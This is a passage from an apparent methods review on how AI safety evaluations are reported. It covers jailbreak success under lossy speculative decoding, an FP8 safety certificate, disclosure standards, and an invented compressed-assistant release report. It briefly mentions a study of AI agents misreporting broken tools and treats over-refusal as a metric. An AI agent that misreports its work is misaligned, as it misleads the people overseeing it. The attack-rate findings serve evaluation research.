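Safety fell much more than ability. When the results are converted back to ordinary scores, the share of attacks stopped was 17 to 18 percentage points lower with the lossy methods than with the standard method, while programming and mathematics scores were only about 3 points lower. A team that tested only for quality could easily have approved a lossy method. Kaplan found one lenient acceptance rule equivalent to the original model on judged quality, but that result would not justify a claim about safety. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) recommends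 testing output quality as well as efficiency before deployment. Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to add attacks to those tests.

Even the standard method scored below 100% in most rows. For Llama on jailbreaks, it fell short by about 7 percentage points, or 15 of the 200 prompts. Rounding, judging errors or a software fault could each be the cause. Comparing the lossy methods with the standard method instead of with a theoretical 100% removes some of that error from the result.

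A report on speculative decoding should state the acceptance rule as well as the temperature. Banterhearts advises treating speculative decoding as safety-neutral only at temperature zero, but Zhang and colleagues still saw large losses at that temperature.

They trace much of the damage to the first few tokens, where a model often commits to refusing or complying. Their method applies the standard rule more strictly there and relaxes it later. It reduced attack success by up to 92.4% while keeping 99.8% of the speed-up.

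### The FP8 certificate

Banterhearts goes beyond reporting equivalence for individual tests. It certifies that teams serving models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on one version of vLLM can store the model's cache in FP8, an 8-bit format, without retesting safety for each batch size, temperature and caching setting it studied. It states these limits clearly and rules out the unconditional claim that FP8 is safe. The certificate relies mainly on two results.

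None of 8,976 pairs of answers to harmful prompts differed in safety between the 16-bit and 8-bit caches. If the pairs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such differences at about 0.03%. But the pairs come from 90 combinations of model, prompt set and serving conditions, with about 100 pairs in each. If combinations with the same prompt set used the same prompts, the study had only about 300 distinct harmful prompts. Treating those prompts as the independent units raises the limit to about 1%, which is still within a 3-point margin.

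A larger problem is that both configurations scored 100% on safety, which is a ceiling effect: the test is too easy to distinguish between them. If a model refuses a prompt by a wide margin, a small change in its calculations will not alter the decision. Banterhearts acknowledges the ceiling but calls it a "design feature", arguing that the study looked for any exception and found none. That is good evidence against a collapse in refusals of obvious requests, but it gives little information about disguised or borderline requests, where a small change is more likely to matter. Kadadekar's speculative decoding paper instead treats the ceiling as a limitation, warning that its tests of models with refusal rates of 97% to 98% have "near-zero power".

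The perfect score is also surprising because Llama 3.2 3B, from one of the model families in the FP8 study, refused only 79% of direct harmful requests in Kadadekar's speculative decoding tests. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain the gap, but the judges in the FP8 study may also have been too lenient.

The second result concerns serving conditions. Banterhearts calculated the effect of FP8 separately for each combination and found effects from −2.23 to +0.76 points, a spread of 2.99 points, which the whitepaper treats as within its 3-point limit. Both extremes come from the prompts used to measure over-refusal. Each combination has roughly 400 pairs, so one answer shifts the effect by about 0.25 points, and one more changed answer at either extreme could have pushed the spread over the limit.

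The whitepaper gives no interval for the spread. A 90% interval would run from about 1.6 to 4.4 points even with the smallest possible standard error, which assumes that all the flips in each of the two extreme combinations went the same way. Although the spread is within the limit, the interval extends above it, so the study has not shown that the effect of FP8 varies by less than 3 points.

The true variation may still be below 3 points. The highest and lowest of many noisy estimates are usually further apart than the true values, so 2.99 is probably too high. Banterhearts also reports average effects within 0.17 points of zero for every serving condition. Those averages seem to weight four prompt sets equally, including three sets of harmful prompts where nothing changed. On the fourth set, which tests over-refusal, the largest average effect would be about 0.7 points, which is still small.

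A better test would include prompts that the 16-bit version sometimes answers, such as disguised requests, and would set the rule for the interval in advance. It would also include a positive control, a configuration already known to be less safe. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points in the quantization study, would be a good choice. If the test still rated that model 100% safe, finding no difference with FP8 would be very weak evidence that FP8 is safe.

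## What do existing standards ask for, and what do published reports disclose?

Readers can dispute Banterhearts' FP8 certificate because the project published its margin, its counts and the argument connecting them to its recommendation. Many release documents give scores and a decision without that argument, so readers have to guess which scores the developer relied on.

Several groups have proposed standards for evaluation reports, but most of these standards cover mainly how evaluators ran a test. To tell a release claim from a diagnostic, a reader also needs to know what the developer did with the result.

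### Five proposals compared

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes a template for reporting the context of an evaluation, such as who carried it out and who paid for it. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026) presents a platform that collects published scores and flags missing information.

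The other two documents are guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), is part of a series by members of NAAIMES. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects discussions among the AI developers in the forum and sorts information by who should be allowed to see it.

| Proposal | Scope | Must a report explain how a result affected the release decision? |
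|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Yes |
| Audit Cards | Any evaluation | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark scores | No |
| Canadian guidance | Any evaluation | No, only what the test was meant to inform |
| Frontier Model Forum tiers | Biological evaluations | Not in detail: the public learns the general risk level, and trusted experts see the full interpretation |

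None of the five standards asks authors to label release claims, diagnostics and operational metrics separately. They barely treat speed and cost as results. STREAM asks reports to state time and token limits because a model with a larger budget may score higher. Audit Cards ask about the auditors' computing power, time and funding because these affect how thorough the audit was.

### How STREAM connects results to decisions

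McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Each of their criteria has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point.

One criterion comes close to separating diagnostics from gate evidence. It requires a report to state, for each benchmark, whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. If a benchmark is not core to the safety assessment, the report must say so explicitly. For a core benchmark, full credit also requires the report to state which scores would count as evidence, why the developer chose them, and whether it chose them before or after the test.

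In the paper's invented example, science undergraduates reach 60%, so a score below that rules out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, and the model needs no more tests. A higher score is only minor evidence of the skill and leads to further testing. Kadadekar's screen for refusals could not justify exempting a model from more tests. The exemption is easier to defend here because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, but it still depends on the model having performed as well as it could.

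Five more criteria cover interpretation, and a developer can answer them once for the whole report:

- What did the developer conclude about the risk, how did this affect its actions, and how much did each evaluation contribute?
- What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer register this beforehand?
- How might the model's performance improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the weights are open?
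- How long did the responsible team have to consider the results before deployment?
- Did anyone disagree about what the results meant?

In the sample answer to the second question, the imaginary developer would raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held. Two of the conditions are that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points and that testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. A model could meet both by a wide margin and still keep the lower rating if it met none of the other three. Readers can object to this rule only because the developer has published it.

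Under STREAM, a report that describes a benchmark as not core earns full credit on the threshold criterion without giving a threshold. A developer could therefore avoid giving any thresholds by describing all its benchmarks that way. The first interpretation question partly closes this loophole, because the developer still has to name the evidence behind its conclusion.

The points could also mislead, because a report earns as much for stating the number of test questions as for explaining the release decision. A report could therefore get a high total without that explanation. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this problem when interpreting the scores by considering a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion.

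The first version of STREAM does not fully cover red-teaming (attempts by people to draw out harmful behaviour) or studies of how much a model helps novices, and it leaves out other risks such as cyberattacks. Scores are based only on the quality of reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

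### What the other proposals add

Audit Cards are most useful for judging the auditors behind a result. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They also ask auditors to describe their own background, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how they were selected and paid, and any independent review. A card would include information such as METR's disclosure that Anthropic could review and edit its draft.

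The cards also have an entry for obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which the findings no longer apply, such as substantial fine-tuning. The same entry would be useful in a release claim, because customers need to know when to stop relying on the claim. But an auditor could complete the whole card without knowing whether the developer had used the audit in its decision.

Ghosh and colleagues address a different problem, that a benchmark's name isn't enough to identify a score. Their platform stores each score under its benchmark family, any composite index, the specific benchmark, the subset of questions and the metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The platform also shows who reported the score and flags missing settings, thin documentation and disagreements between sources.

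This would also help readers of refusal rates, since XSTest gives a different result depending on whether the evaluator includes its unsafe prompts. But the record doesn't show what the score was for, so a result that decided a release would look the same as one that nobody used. Ghosh and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems, which a record can link to.

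ISED comes closer, because it asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts of use it applies to. It also asks for the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. A statement of purpose lets readers check whether a developer used a test for something it wasn't designed to do, but only if the developer discloses how it used the test.

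The Frontier Model Forum divides information into three tiers by who should see it. The public may see the research question, general method, redacted sample tasks, main findings and limitations of the study. Only trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, should see full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets form the third tier and should go only to those responsible for addressing the risk.

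This arrangement conflicts with STREAM on the point that matters most for release claims. The Forum would publish general risk levels, before and after mitigations, but keep most of the reasoning behind them in the second tier. It allows some of the interpretation to be public at a high level, so a developer could name the tests its decision depended on.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

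*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most evaluations, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately, then all three settled disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

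For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. Accounts of individual evaluations met fewer criteria. OpenAI's accounts of two o3 benchmarks at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria and 8 of 22. The highest counts for Claude and Gemini evaluations were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19, respectively.

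The companies often omitted different information. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but didn't include scores for human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic included those scores without giving confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by adding information that a competitor had published.

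Some omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

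The o3 report used an easier form of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a form in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier form couldn't detect this improvement, so its result would be poor evidence that o3 posed no additional risk.

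None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of how evaluators had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how they combined into a higher or lower risk level. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Readers therefore could not reconstruct either company's full decision rule from its report.

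These findings cover only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, so the omissions don't show that anyone ignored the standard. The sample also favoured good reporting, because Reed and colleagues chose from companies that already published a lot. The three researchers had all helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some criteria differently. The 2026 documents on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra explain more of the reasoning in places, but two prominent releases are too few to establish what current practice is.

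### Missing information about auditors

Staufer and colleagues examined a wider set of 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The averages were as follows.

| Information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
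| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of auditors | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the information readers need to judge the auditors' independence. Only seven of the 20 reports described the auditors' access or resources. Three discussed selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, but mostly for people hired to provide a human baseline rather than for the auditors. None gave obsolescence criteria.

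Practice varied even within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44 on a three-point scale. This suggests that the company could have given more detail in the weaker ones, although the scale is too coarse for fine comparisons.

### About 102,000 published scores

Ghosh and colleagues measured reporting on a much larger scale. Their platform covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each included the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on answer length from 95.6%.

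Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outside parties reported only 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers reported none. This comparison is more useful than the overall rate because it covers the same models and tests.

The second main finding, that documentation for the median benchmark is only 10.7% complete, needs more caution. This is equivalent to three complete fields out of the 28 the platform looks for. Many of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, which the platform had for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore had no such description, but it may be well documented in a paper that the platform hadn't yet processed. Two fields that were always empty, a preregistration link and a maintenance status, are specific to Evaluation Cards, so earlier reports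 had no reason to supply them in that form.

For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so independent checks were rare. Scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric. Different settings probably explain some of these gaps, but the threshold does not account for chance. On a 40-question test, two answers make a difference of 5 percentage points.

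Safety benchmarks had more independent reporting than other benchmarks. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% of results for agents. This is encouraging for public benchmarks, but developers also rely on private tests that outside parties can't run.

### Laws and official codes

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, official guidance and company policies. Only eight required or recommended disclosure of how auditors were selected and paid, and only two covered the auditors' access and resources. The European Union's rules did best among the regulations and covered every part of an audit card, at least in general terms. For the EU, they assessed the AI Act and the third draft of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

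The EU published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. The report includes evaluation results and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The public may see much less, because the Code calls for a published summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

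California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also publish a general framework describing how they use such assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. As signed in 2025, the law does not expressly require developers to explain how a particular result affected a particular release.

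Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires separate labels for release claims, diagnostics and operational metrics.

### The case against fuller disclosure

The most serious objection to detailed reports is that they can help people cause harm. A full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards also gives attackers instructions, and a biological threat model can draw attention to a method that few people had considered. ISED and the Frontier Model Forum respond by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The Forum suggests that developers could share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

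Tiered disclosure helps less if it also hides the reasoning behind a decision, which is often safe to publish. For example, a report can state that a score below 60% would rule out a capability and that the model scored 52%, because this gives an attacker very little. It can still withhold which part of a weapons protocol the model got right, which is much more dangerous to disclose.

The Forum notes that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. This makes sense because, if the claim is correct, disclosure would reveal less that is dangerous. Outside scrutiny is also especially valuable here, since this is the claim that under-elicitation can most easily make false.

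A second objection is that publishing a test can ruin it, because later models may train on the questions. ISED recommends withholding a large share of each test set and comparing scores on the public and private parts to detect contamination. Reed and colleagues argue that one sample question carries much less risk than the full set. Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. The report's short description didn't make clear whether they required reasoning or just recall, but a redacted example could have.

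Disclosure also takes up scarce staff time. McCaslin and colleagues list 15 criteria for a multiple-choice benchmark with human scores for comparison, not counting their five on interpretation. A report on ten such benchmarks would need up to 150 entries, although developers can reuse some descriptions. Staufer and colleagues accept that careful reporting may leave auditors less time for the audit itself, especially at small organisations. Ghosh and colleagues try to reduce the work by automatically collecting information from existing documents.

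The effort of reporting is a much weaker reason to omit information about the release decision. A developer answers STREAM's five questions on interpretation once per report, and it should already know the answers if it made the decision carefully. A report on ten benchmarks would need only five such entries, about 3% of the total. Omitting them would save very little time and leave readers without an explanation of how to use the rest of the report.

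Standard forms can also lead people to fill in boxes without giving useful information. ISED warns that rigid templates may encourage gaming or discourage better methods. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for concrete facts, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of a general description of how the developer built the test. Ghosh and colleagues score each benchmark's documentation for completeness, but chose not to add letter grades, pass marks or rankings. Someone could still raise the score by filling in fields, and readers have to decide which omissions are serious.

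### Trade secrets and outside reviewers

Companies also want to protect commercial information. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to a rival. One source said that information the companies considered secret could also be needed to judge a model's risk.

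Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

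When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows a developer to share them with an independent reviewer, such as a government institute, and include the reviewer's statement about them in the report. This can work well if the reviewer has enough access and is free to report problems, but the statement may add little if the developer decides what the reviewer sees.

The terms of an external assessment can limit its access and scope. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and could choose which staff Apollo spoke to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.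 The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation had sued OpenAI.

The assessments still have value despite these limits. Apollo was due to work inside OpenAI for four months, which could reveal far more than tests through a public API. But a report that cites an outside reviewer should state what the reviewer could see, what the developer withheld and who approved the text. Audit Cards already have places to report the reviewer's access and independence, the two subjects that the 20 reports covered least.

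## What does a report that keeps the three apart look like?

The following case is invented. A team runs a customer assistant with 16-bit weights and wants to replace it with a 4-bit version on new serving software. Before testing, it sets two conditions for release, both based on the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval:

- In the single-turn test, which has 2,000 separate harmful requests, the upper end for the share answered must be below 1%.
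- In the multi-turn test, a simulated user works towards a harmful request over several messages. There are 400 such conversations, and the upper end must be below 3%.

The team also requires every planned case to run. When the results arrive, a manager writes this summary:

> All checks passed, and the new assistant is 35% faster.

The manager could defend each part of that sentence. Both upper ends are under their limits, at 0.85% and 2.8%. The refusal-template screen rates the new version as low risk, the quality score hasn't changed, and the 95th-percentile response time has fallen by 35%.

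The summary is still misleading. "All checks" combines the two release conditions with two diagnostics that cannot support a release. The 35% describes only the slow end of the range, since the median fell by 26%. The summary also leaves out a rise in over-refusal. Most seriously, the figure of 2.8% comes from 310 conversations, because the other 90 timed out. A correct summary would read:

> We are holding the release of the 4-bit assistant. It met the single-turn condition, but 90 of the 400 multi-turn conversations did not finish, so we cannot yet say whether it met the multi-turn condition. We will rerun those 90. The 95th-percentile response time fell from 1,900 to 1,240 ms, and over-refusal rose from 4.1% to 5.0%.

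### The report

The full report fits in one table.

| | New version | Rule or old version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DECISION: HOLD** | 90 multi-turn conversations did not finish | Release only if both conditions pass and every planned case runs | Rerun the 90 |
| **RELEASE CONDITIONS** | | | |
| Single-turn harmful requests | Planned 2,000, completed 2,000, answered 9 (0.45%; interval 0.24% to 0.85%) | Upper end below 1% | Pass |
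| Multi-turn harmful requests | Planned 400, completed 310, answered 3 (0.97%; interval 0.3% to 2.8%) | Upper end below 3% | Undetermined |
| **DIAGNOSTICS** | | | |
| Refusal-template screen | Low risk | Compared with old version | Full testing still required |
| Answer quality | Unchanged | Compared with old version | No follow-up |
| **OPERATIONAL DELTAS** | | | |
| Response time, 95th percentile | 1,240 ms | 1,900 ms | −660 ms (−35%) |
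| Response time, median | 610 ms | 820 ms | −210 ms (−26%) |
| Over-refusal | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 41 of 1,000 (4.1%) | +0.9 points (interval −0.2 to +2.0) |

An appendix would give the rest of the configuration, including the system prompt, the filter, the software versions, the GPU and the load.

The report should define "hold", because other gates treat the same situation differently. In Maiorano's gate, a hold means that a build narrowly missed a target. Liu's rule for document packages has no hold, so missing evidence fails the release however good the other results are. All of these rules keep the system from shipping, but a reader who knows only Maiorano's would think the assistant had been fully tested and had narrowly missed a target.

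The multi-turn row also needs a sentence on how much the 90 missing conversations could matter. Zeloni and colleagues label evidence as observed, declared, inferred or missing, and require a statement of impact for anything missing. Here the team can calculate it. If all 400 conversations were complete, the condition would allow at most five answered requests, since five give an interval with an upper end of 2.9% and six give 3.2%. The assistant has already answered three, so the condition fails if it answers more than two in the missing conversations, which make up almost a quarter of the test.

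The operational block describes a change to both the weights and the serving software, so the team can report that the new version responds sooner, but not that the 4-bit weights caused the speedup. To separate the two causes, the team would have to time the old weights on the new software.

### Completing the run

The team raises the time limit and reruns the 90 conversations. It doesn't rerun the 310 that had finished, because doing so could turn the three failures among them into passes. All 90 now finish, and the assistant answers 8 of them. The total is 11 of 400, or 2.75%, and the upper end of the interval is 4.9%. The condition fails, so the decision changes from hold to reject.

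The observed rate is still below 3%, so a team that hadn't fixed its rule in advance could have called this a pass. Pooling the two tests would also have hidden the problem, because 20 answered requests out of 2,400 is only 0.83%.

A failed condition means that the team has not shown the rate to be below 3%. The rate could still be on either side of 3%, since the interval runs from 1.5% to 4.9%. The result also doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one, because the team never ran the multi-turn test on the old version. Running the old version on the same 400 conversations would be a useful diagnostic. If it did equally badly, the assistant that customers use now would have the same problem.

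The final report should include both runs. NAAIMES advises evaluators to document problems and any fixes, and to tag logs with the purpose of each run and how it relates to the others. Without that record, a reader of the final table could not tell that the team had changed the time limit halfway through.

### Why timed-out cases can differ from completed ones

The assistant answered 8.9% of the conversations that had timed out, compared with 1.0% of the others. If the 11 failures had fallen at random among the 400 conversations, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 1,000. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so the time limit probably removed a larger share of them.

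*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models to study when models act in ways that people would not approve of. About 6% of the samples failed. Such failures bias a result when samples with longer outputs or more turns fail more often and also tend to score differently.

The size of the bias can sometimes be measured. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes mathematics tests in which some answers hit a length limit before the model reached a conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, dropping those answers, which made up 8.6% of one problem set, lowered the measured error rate on that set from 37.1% to 31.2%.

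A longer limit would not have been enough for all of them. In a separate check, 37% of the problems that Llama had failed to finish were still unfinished at three times the original limit, which suggests that the model would never have stopped. The invented team was lucky that all 90 conversations finished. Before a rerun, a team should decide how to count one that doesn't. For a mathematics test, *Auditing the Judge* suggests that an evaluation of the whole system could count it as a failure. For a safety test, the judge should at least read the unfinished text, because a customer who sees the answer as it streams may already have read something harmful.

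Missing cases can also come mostly from one model, which distorts comparisons. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested how AI agents report a broken tool, and excluded 84 of 480 runs. None of the excluded runs came from GPT models. Llama models tended to retry endlessly when a tool returned an error code they didn't recognise, and 37 of the exclusions came from tests with malformed results of that kind. The paper argues that the exclusions do not confound its comparison of the valid runs. That is true of the runs that finished, but the Llama figures leave out the occasions when the model got stuck. A customer choosing between the models would want to know how often each one gets stuck as well as how it behaves when it finishes.

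The bias can also make a system look less safe. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise risks, six outputs from frontier models were missing because the providers' safety filters had reacted to the content. If a product includes the same filter, the user would probably have received nothing harmful in those cases. The direction of the bias depends on why cases are missing, so the report should give the reason as well as the count. *AURA-Eval* does this well, listing generation failures and judge exclusions for each model and giving each metric its own denominator.

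A case can go missing even after the model has answered, if the judge refuses to score it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude, used as the judge for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the model had answered. The safety average therefore covered only four questions. All eight earlier sets of results had the same gap, and none of the reports had mentioned it.

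### Wording that each result permits

The error in the manager's summary came from the writing, not the testing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, propose a way to prevent such errors when a language model drafts a report from finished statistics. Before the model writes anything, a ledger records each claim's source, numbers, direction, permitted strength and forbidden phrases. Software inserts the numbers, and the model writes only the linking text.

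In the main example, a brain-imaging study found 10,041 connections that differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index. The ledger entry lists both numbers together and marks the phrase "independent obesity effect" as forbidden, so a report can't present the larger number alone as proof of such an effect.

Fan and colleagues also had a reviewer read 120 summaries of clinical trial results for each method. With the ledger, none of the summaries reversed the direction of a result. With six other methods, between 5.6% and 14.3% of the summaries that stated a clear direction had it backwards. The test favours the ledger, which already contains the correct direction. The method controls only how a report presents its results, so a mistake in the recorded statistics would appear in every version.

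The trial test left out findings of no significant difference. Fan and colleagues note that null or inconclusive findings would need a neutral entry that rules out any suggestion of benefit. A hold needs a similar entry, under which writers may not use either "passed" or "failed".

A team can do the same thing without any software by agreeing on the wording before anyone drafts an announcement. For the invented assistant, the list could be:

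| Result | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn pass | "The tested configuration answered 9 of 2,000 single-turn harmful requests and met our 1% limit." | "The assistant answers fewer than 1% of harmful requests." |
| Multi-turn, before the rerun | "Of 400 planned conversations, 90 did not finish. The condition is undetermined." | "The assistant passed, with an upper bound of 2.8%." |
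| Multi-turn, after the rerun | "The assistant answered 11 of 400. The upper bound is 4.9%, so it failed our 3% condition." | "At 2.75%, the assistant is within our limit." "Compression made the assistant less safe." |
| Low-risk screen | "The screen gave no early warning. Full testing is still required." | "Screened as safe." |
| Unchanged quality score | "The score on our quality test did not change." | "The new version is as good as the old one." |
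| Response time | "With new weights and new serving software, the 95th percentile fell from 1,900 to 1,240 ms." | "35% faster." "4-bit weights cut waiting times by 35%." |
| Over-refusal | "The new version declined 50 of 1,000 harmless requests, up from 41. The rise could be chance." | "Over-refusal is unchanged." "The assistant is now more cautious about harm." |

Most of the forbidden sentences leave out a limit that the permitted ones include. The first applies the result of a single-message test to all harmful requests, and the multi-turn result contradicts it. According to ExecutiveGov, draft US guidance from NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, similarly advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

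### Supported, licensed and forbidden claims

Banterhearts' whitepaper, the source of the FP8 certificate, sorts its ten main claims into tiers. A "supported" claim has direct evidence, a confidence interval and no caveat. A "licensed" claim has evidence within a scope stated in the main text. A "forbidden" claim is one that the evidence specifically rejects. The claims table also has a "Where it stops" column, which gives limits such as model size or software version.

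That column would help an outside reader because it puts the limit beside the claim, where someone copying the claim will see it. The entry for the single-turn pass could be "single messages only; this configuration; these 2,000 requests".

The tier names would help much less. The definition of "supported" allows no caveat, but all six supported claims have limits in the last column, so an outsider would struggle to see how they differ from the two licensed ones. "Licensed" could also suggest that some authority has approved the claim.

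The whitepaper uses "forbidden" both for claims it considers false and for claims that are merely unproven, a difference readers may want to know. One forbidden claim is that internal probes can predict a loss of safety after quantization. The whitepaper calls this claim falsified, which is too strong a word for a study of 17 rows. Another is that FP8 is safe unconditionally. No experiment in the whitepaper disproves that claim, but a limited set of tests could never establish it.

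The invented report also contains a result that fits none of the tiers. Before the rerun, the evidence neither supported nor rejected the claim that the assistant met the multi-turn condition. Banterhearts has the same problem, and its decision table uses extra labels such as "monitor", "untested" and "scaffolded-only", its term for configurations that still need their own tests.

Stating a limit is useful only if the report's conclusions stay within it. The whitepaper warns that its experiments varied one serving setting at a time and did not measure combinations. Its worked example is an assistant that differs from the baseline in batch size, caching and temperature at once. The whitepaper concludes that the team holds a "measured, not assumed" certificate for its exact configuration, even though the experiments did not test that combination.

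The tiers are more useful inside a team. A press officer who sees "forbidden" beside a sentence knows not to publish it, without needing to understand Wilson intervals. For outsiders, plain descriptions would work better, such as "shown within these limits", "not shown", "not tested" and "contradicted by the results". The final multi-turn result would be labelled "not shown", which is also the correct reading of its interval of 1.5% to 4.9%.

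### A checklist for authors

- Put the decision first, and define any word such as "hold" that other teams use differently.
- Copy each release condition as you wrote it before testing, with its date. State whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the end of an interval.
- For each condition, give the number of cases planned, completed and labelled. List timeouts, crashes and refusals by the judge separately.
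- Identify the configuration. Ulurmak and Kurban ask for the date of access, the checkpoint or API identifier, the decoding settings and the safeguards, and for a note of whether the result held after a provider's update.
- Keep diagnostics in their own block, and state what action each one permits.
- Give operational changes in absolute values as well as percentages, and list everything that changed between the two versions.
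- Report every rerun, and keep the full logs of both the tested model and the judge.
- Agree on the forbidden wordings before anyone writes the announcement.

### A checklist for readers

- Find the decision, then find the results that could have changed it. If the report doesn't identify them, treat its scores as diagnostics.
- Compare the tested configuration with the one you will use.
- Compare the planned and completed cases. If some are missing, work out whether the condition would still pass if all of them had gone badly.
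- Check whether the whole interval is on the safe side of the limit, or only the observed rate.
- Cross out the diagnostics and the speed figures, and see whether the remaining evidence still justifies the release.
- Read the headline again after the tables, and look for limits that it has dropped.
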